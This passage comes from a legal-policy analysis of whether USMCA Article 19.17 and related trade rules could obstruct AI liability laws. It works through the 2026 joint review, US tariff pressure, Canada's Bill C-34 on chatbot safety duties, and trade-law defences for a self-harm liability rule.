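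The letter probably does not cover later legislation, because "existing" most naturally means the legal system as it stood in 2019. Japan has since amended the 2001 act, which has required large platforms to respond promptly to removal requests from April 2025. That duty is probably compatible with Article 18 even without the letter, because it does not make the platform liable as the author. A new law making AI developers liable for output would also have to satisfy Article 18 without relying on the letter. It is less clear whether the letter would cover a Japanese court applying the country's old negligence rules to a chatbot for the first time. The letter extends to "judicial decisions" as well as statutes, and Japan could argue that applying an old rule to a new product leaves the existing system unchanged.

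### Mexico since July 2023

Mexico's three-year delay is over, and Article 19.17 now binds it in full. Mexico has no general statute like Section 230, and its compliance depends largely on how judges apply ordinary civil law. But treaties rank higher there than in the United States or Canada. Article 133 of the Mexican constitution makes them part of the country's supreme law, and the Supreme Court has placed them above federal statutes. A company sued in Mexico can therefore argue that the judge must apply Article 19.17 directly. The judge might answer that the article binds only governments and gives companies no rights.

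In July 2025, Mexico replaced the telecommunications law named in Annex 19-A. The annex's understanding about network neutrality refers to two articles of the old law. Mexico can argue that new rules with the same content deserve the same treatment, but the United States and Canada have not agreed to that in the annex. This uncertainty matters little for AI liability because the understanding concerns a service's freedom to block material, not its liability for what it publishes.

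### The 2026 review

The USMCA expires on 1 July 2036 unless all three governments extend it. At the first joint review, on 1 July 2026, the United States refused to extend the agreement in its current form, as Greenberg Traurig's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) reports. The governments must now review the agreement every year. They can still extend it for 16 years at any time if the three leaders confirm the extension in writing, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). Meanwhile the agreement, including Article 19.17, stays in force. The article could end sooner if a government withdrew, which requires six months' notice.

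Later in July the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, hoped to offer "options" for renewal by the end of the year, according to The Canadian Press' *Trump's trade czar says he hopes to give Canada CUSMA 'options'* (2026). Greer also wanted "digital trade alignment" in a separate deal with Canada. The talks on that deal collapsed on 21 August. New duties took effect just after midnight, according to Appleton's *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026). Global News' *U.S.-Canada trade talks have collapsed* (2026) puts them at 50 percent on billions of dollars of Canadian goods. Digital policy doesn't seem to have caused the collapse. According to Geist's *Culture Off the Table?* (2026), the two sides had apparently agreed on its main outlines, and Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed late American demands on culture, cars and sovereignty.

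Carney and President Trump met for just under 20 minutes on 18 November, and Carney described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*, 2026). In early December, Greer suggested that the three countries could reach an interim agreement at the upcoming G20 summit, though technical work might still follow (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026).

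A revised USMCA could keep, change or drop Article 19.17. Congress might have to approve the revision, and the Wilson Center's *What 'Not Renewed' Means* points out that the fast-track procedure used for the original agreement expired in 2021. Without that procedure, members of Congress who failed to get the article removed in 2019 might have more opportunity to amend or delay the text.

### Newer trade deals and tariffs

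The United States has meanwhile turned to other digital commitments. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), from the technology-industry group CCIA, covers ten recent "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade" with partners from Argentina to Taiwan. All ten forbid discrimination against American digital products, and nine also cover digital services. The paper sorts the digital provisions into about a dozen categories, none of which is liability for other people's content. These deals therefore don't include a copy of Article 19.17 as standard, although one has a provision on internet content that could overlap with it.

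The two kinds of promise restrict different laws. A country that held every chatbot company, domestic or foreign, liable for false output would comply with a ban on discrimination but might still break a clause like Article 19.17. A liability law that applied only to the largest companies would be easier to challenge as discriminatory, because many of those companies are American. Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, described this difficulty in *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026).

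Enforcement is also simpler under the new agreements. In most of them, a government that thinks its partner has broken a promise consults where practicable and can then act under its own law, without waiting for a panel to find a breach. The agreement with Bangladesh expressly lets the United States bring back its earlier tariffs if consultations fail.

Canada's digital services tax shows how much faster tariff threats can work than a treaty complaint. The tax was 3 percent of the revenue large technology companies earned from Canadian users. In August 2024 the United States requested consultations under the USMCA's services and investment chapters. Ten months later no panel had ruled. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and threatened new tariffs. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would drop the tax. The United States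 could also threaten tariffs over an AI liability law, whether or not Article 19.17 forbids such a law.

Such a concession may not last, because it guarantees Canada nothing in return. Dropping the tax did not spare Canada the August 2026 duties, and the Bloc Québécois leader, Yves-François Blanchet, has since called on Carney to bring it back, according to *Culture change* (Collins, 2026).

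## Which AI liability laws could the clauses obstruct?

A law that makes a platform pay damages for AI-generated content its users post is the most exposed to a treaty complaint. Governments have more freedom to hold a company liable for its own model's output, because the authorship exception probably covers most of it. Safety duties backed by fines, reporting duties, copyright law and criminal law are even less exposed. No panel has interpreted Article 19.17, so this ranking is based only on the text.

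| Kind of law | Example | Exposure | Treaty words that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform liability for users' AI content | NO FAKES Act (US bill) | High | "as an information content provider" |
| Developer liability for a model's own output | California's AB 316 | Low to moderate | "created, or developed" |
| Liability when a user harms others with a model's help | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Low to moderate | "harms related to information" |
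| Product liability for unsafe design | AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Low | "as an information content provider" |
| Safety duties backed by fines | Chatbot duties in Canada's Bill C-34 | Low | "liability for harms" |
| Reporting and audit duties | Safety plans in Bill C-34 | Very low | "liability for harms" |
| Copyright | Existing copyright statutes | None | "pertaining to intellectual property" |
| Criminal law | Offences in the US Take It Down Act | None | "enforcing any criminal law" |

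### Laws that award damages

The NO FAKES Act, which US senators reintroduced in April 2025, would let people sue over unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness. A platform could be liable if it received a proper notice and left the copy up. If a user posted a cloned video of a dentist promoting a fake cure, making the platform pay for the harm would come close to treating it as the video's author. The US government could answer, as the trial judge in Quebec did, that the platform is liable for ignoring a notice. The bill's sponsors also label it an intellectual-property law for the purposes of Section 230, but that label might not count under the USMCA, whose intellectual-property chapter defines the term by WTO categories such as copyright, trademarks and patents. Those categories do not include a person's voice or face.

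The clauses are less likely to obstruct the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and the Act does not let victims sue the platform for damages.

The main uncertainty about a model's own output comes from the argument that nobody created a falsehood the model produced at random. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. A trade panel would still decide for itself who created the output, but AB 316 only removes a defense and does not make developers liable for other people's words.

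The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2023, would have gone further by removing the statute's protection from claims involving a service's use of generative AI. It seems this would have included claims over a chatbot that accurately quoted somebody else's libel, where Article 19.17 would probably still protect the company. But removing a statutory defence doesn't itself impose liability, so a breach would arise only if a court then held the company liable as the author. Senator Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill in December 2023, and it lapsed with that Congress.

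The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue over defective design or missing warnings. A suit over a companion app's missing age check would treat the company as a manufacturer. If the only defect was in the app's words, the government could instead rely on the authorship exception.

The same exception matters when a user asks a model how to make a poison and then kills a neighbour with it. The treaty's phrase "harms related to information" is broad enough to cover the death. If the model wrote the instructions, a government could hold the developer liable, but if it only displayed a web page, the developer could argue that the page's author is responsible. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state sue over catastrophic harms. It excluded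 harms from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, which would have kept many cases where someone else wrote the information out of court.

In December 2025 Durbin and Senator Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. Repeal alone would probably not break the treaty, because footnote 7 lets a country comply through judge-made law. But American courts have had little reason to develop that law since 1996, and if they returned to the *Prodigy* ruling, platforms that moderate content would be liable as publishers of their users' posts. A bill that replaced Section 230 with a narrower immunity could avoid that result. The repeal bill, the AI LEAD Act and the NO FAKES Act will all lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

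Article 19.17 has an exception for intellectual property, so a country does not risk violating it by making a developer pay for training on pirated books or for output that copies a novel.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would rely on a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, instead of lawsuits. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), it would cover public chatbots that converse like people and can simulate a lasting relationship. The rules would apply to such a chatbot if it reached a number of users that the government has yet to set, or if the cabinet designated it.

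Operators would have to take adequate measures against the risk of their chatbots communicating seven kinds of harmful content, including content that induces a child to self-harm and content that incites violence. They would also have to curb chatbots passing as human, giving advice while posing as licensed professionals, encouraging self-harm or violence, and manipulating users into an attachment that may isolate them. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause death or serious injury, the chatbot would have to break off immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

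Breaking these duties could cost an operator C$10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever is greater. Defying the Commission's orders or misleading it would be an offence, with a maximum fine of C$20 million or 5 percent of global revenue. Operators could plead due diligence. No offence would carry a prison term, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

The House of Commons debated the bill in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government's majority lets Miller decide which amendments succeed. The Senate has not yet considered the bill.

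A fine for neglecting these duties probably isn't "liability for harms related to information". Paragraph 3 of Article 19.17 refers only to "liability", so the added words "for harms" in paragraph 2 suggest responsibility for damage someone has suffered. The Commission could fine an operator for lacking a crisis feature before any user came to harm, and an operator that had taken due care could escape a fine even if a user died. Some of the duties also have little to do with any particular piece of information. The blogger arcanistzed, in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, points out that preventing manipulative attachment may require looking at a user's relationship with the chatbot across several conversations.

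The United States could reply that the duties are meant to reduce harm from content, and that a fine of 3 percent of global revenue exceeds most damages awards. This reply would be stronger if the Commission set fines by counting harmful messages. Even then, the operator's own model would have written most of those messages, so the authorship exception would apply.

Canada is more exposed on social networks, where users write the posts. Networks would have 24 hours to remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. In *Written Without a Shield*, the trade lawyer Appleton (2026) argues that these removal orders engage Article 19.17. But an order to remove a post is not in itself liability for the harm the post caused, and the United States would find it awkward to complain about the rule on intimate images, given its own Take It Down Act.

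Appleton sees the sharpest conflict between the chatbot duties and Article 19.16 of the USMCA, which protects source code and algorithms. A company has to change how its model behaves to stop it from manipulating users, and in Appleton's view the agreement prevents Canada from forcing such changes. That seems to go too far, because by Appleton's own account the article bars a government from demanding the transfer of code or algorithms, or access to them. A company could retrain its model without showing anyone the code.

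Article 19.16 is more relevant to reporting and audit duties. Chatbot operators would have to file safety plans with risk assessments and statistics, and the Commission could order them to give researchers access to the data behind the plans. These rules don't determine who is liable for harm, so they fall outside Article 19.17. But if the data included source code, Canada would have to rely on Article 19.16's exception for specific investigations and proceedings, which may not cover general research. Public Citizen's *Making NAFTA Worse* raises the same concern about AI transparency laws generally.

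Canada could not easily defend the bill as criminal law. MediaPolicy.ca says the government's "obvious rebuttal" to critics of the bill's hate-speech definition is that the bill is not criminal legislation. It is less clear whether a prosecution for defying an order would count as criminal. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which reviews the bill against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, explains that a fine can count as truly penal if it is out of proportion to its regulatory purpose. But that test decides which rights an accused person has, and a trade panel need not adopt it.

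Tariffs are a more immediate danger than a panel. According to Appleton, the US Trade Representative found on 1 June 2026 that Brazilian court orders telling American platforms to remove content were "unreasonable" under US trade law, and proposed a 25 percent tariff. The US could treat Canada's removal orders the same way. Miller insisted in June that Canada would not back down on the bill (Van Dyk, 2026, *‘Kids just aren’t on the bargaining table’*).

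Appleton supports the bill but wants Canada to prepare a defence now. One proposed defence is the USMCA's security exception, which covers measures a government "considers necessary" for its essential security. That might work for content inciting attacks on infrastructure, but preventing a teenager's suicide is hard to describe as a matter of essential security. Appleton also wants Canada to negotiate an understanding like the one the United States obtained for FOSTA. Canada may not need one for child sexual abuse material, because Annex 19-A already covers the sexual exploitation of children. An understanding would help more with intimate images of adults.

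### Defending a self-harm law under the general exceptions

Suppose Canada went beyond Bill C-34 and made chatbot companies pay damages when a user in distress dies after a chatbot quotes them a web page that encourages suicide. Somebody else wrote the page, so the authorship exception might not apply, and Canada might need the general exceptions. Those exceptions come from Article XIV of the WTO's services agreement, and Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, calls them narrow. WTO rulings don't bind a USMCA panel, but a panel would probably follow their method because the text is the same.

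Canada would start by choosing an aim from Article XIV, and the natural choice is protecting human life or health. Protecting public morals is riskier because the understanding in Annex 19-A doesn't extend to suicide, and the panel in the Mexican corn dispute rejected a public-morals defence.

Canada would then have to show that the law is necessary for that aim. In a 2005 case about American bans on online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body weighed the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the restriction on trade. Preventing suicide is as important as any aim. The law's contribution would be harder to prove. Families receive damages only after a death, so the law protects life only if the prospect of paying damages makes companies build safer chatbots. Canada would therefore want evidence that companies had added safeguards in response to earlier lawsuits.

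The United States could propose measures that restrict trade less, and Canada would then have to explain why they were not reasonably available or would protect users less well. The obvious alternative would be Bill C-34's duty to interrupt the conversation, backed by fines. Canada could answer that it uses both this duty and damages, since damages also give companies a reason to fix interruptions that fail. Its case would be stronger if liability applied only to companies that had neglected reasonable precautions. Strict liability would burden careful companies too, and Canada would have to show that this extra burden saved lives.

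Finally, Canada would have to show that it did not apply the law in an arbitrarily discriminatory way or as a disguised restriction on trade. The United States failed this test in the gambling case. The Appellate Body accepted that the bans were necessary, but another American statute appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. Canada would run a similar risk if it exempted a Canadian chatbot that posed the same danger as its American competitors.

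### Do the clauses deter reform?

Critics think the clauses discourage legislatures from changing the law even if no government ever complains. In a May 2021 letter to President Biden, Economic Liberties (2021) and other public interest groups warned that trade agreements "freezing Section 230" would stop Congress from making any changes. This claim is too broad even for the bills they listed. One of these, the PACT Act, would have required platforms to explain their moderation policies, which is different from making them liable for harm. The SAFE TECH Act is a better example of a bill the clauses could obstruct, because it would have removed Section 230's protection from paid content, and Article 19.17 has no exception for advertisements that someone else wrote.

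In *Exporting the First Amendment Through Trade*, the legal scholar Liu (2021) argues that US negotiators mainly wanted the clauses to make Section 230 harder to overhaul at home, and cared less about changing foreign law. Liu inferred this from the fact that the United States let Japan keep its notice-based law and gave Mexico a delay and several qualifications. But negotiators make concessions for many reasons, and Lighthizer attributed the policy to instructions from Congress. Liu also conceded that lawmakers who were serious about reform might ignore the treaty.

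William Reinsch, a trade specialist, answered the 2021 letter in CSIS's *Defending the Rules*. He pointed out that American law prevails over a trade agreement when the two conflict. He expected opponents of reform to cite the agreements anyway, but wrote that this "should not by itself persuade anybody". His argument does not resolve Cruz's objection that reform could put the United States in breach of the agreements.

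In *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Barfield (2024) argued that nobody in the debates over AI regulation had raised an alarm about the USMCA. But Barfield was writing about cross-border data and relied on an exception for legitimate public policy that Article 19.17 doesn't contain. Appleton has since raised such an alarm about Bill C-34.

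There is little evidence that the clauses have deterred legislation. In 2021, a Mexican senator proposed requiring large social networks to get a regulator's authorisation. According to Economic Liberties, an industry association that included Facebook and Twitter objected that this would violate the USMCA. Mexico did not adopt the proposal, but the proposal had also met free-speech objections, and a licensing rule has little to do with Article 19.17. In the United States, Congress passed the Take It Down Act despite the treaty. Deterrence is more plausible in Canada and Mexico, because they have more to fear from American tariffs than the United States has from theirs.

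American states face a more direct obstacle. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatens states with lawsuits by a Justice Department task force over their AI laws, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*. Only the federal government can enforce the USMCA against a state, so the task force could add Article 19.17 to its arguments. Its case would be weak against a law like AB 316, but stronger against one that made platforms liable for their users' AI images.

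### What the industry wants from the USMCA review

In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), CCIA, a technology-industry group, asked the US Trade Representative in November 2025 to preserve Article 19.17. It argued that many internet services would not exist if they had to monitor everything users post and pay for the harm. It also found "no credible evidence" that the USMCA's digital rules would constrain reasonable changes to American law. Yet CCIA wants to keep the rules partly because they help the United States challenge barriers abroad. Article 19.17 binds all three countries in the same words, so if it can stop Canada from making hosts liable, it forbids the same law in the United States.

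CCIA also proposed an annex on AI, which would confirm that the core rules of several chapters, including digital trade, apply to AI systems. The annex would have a limited effect on Article 19.17, because most chatbots already meet the definition of an interactive computer service and the authorship exception would stay as it is. A company could still argue that the governments would not have confirmed that the rules apply to AI if the exception removed nearly all AI output from Article 19.17. Canada and Mexico could prevent that argument by adding a sentence that treats a model's output as information its supplier created.

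Other parts of the proposed annex would affect AI laws more directly. They would bar governments from demanding a model's weights as a condition of selling an AI application, and from using "arbitrary" thresholds based on users or computing power in mandatory rules. The restriction on thresholds could give the United States a new argument against Bill C-34, which would apply to chatbots above a certain number of users.

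Public Citizen reports that nearly every major industry group asked to keep the whole digital trade chapter. It objects to the proposal on model weights because auditors may need them to find security flaws or dangerous behaviour, and it wants the governments to delete the protection for intermediaries. In Canada, the digital-rights group OpenMedia focused its 2025 submission to Ottawa, *CUSMA Consultation review*, on the rules about data transfers and source code.
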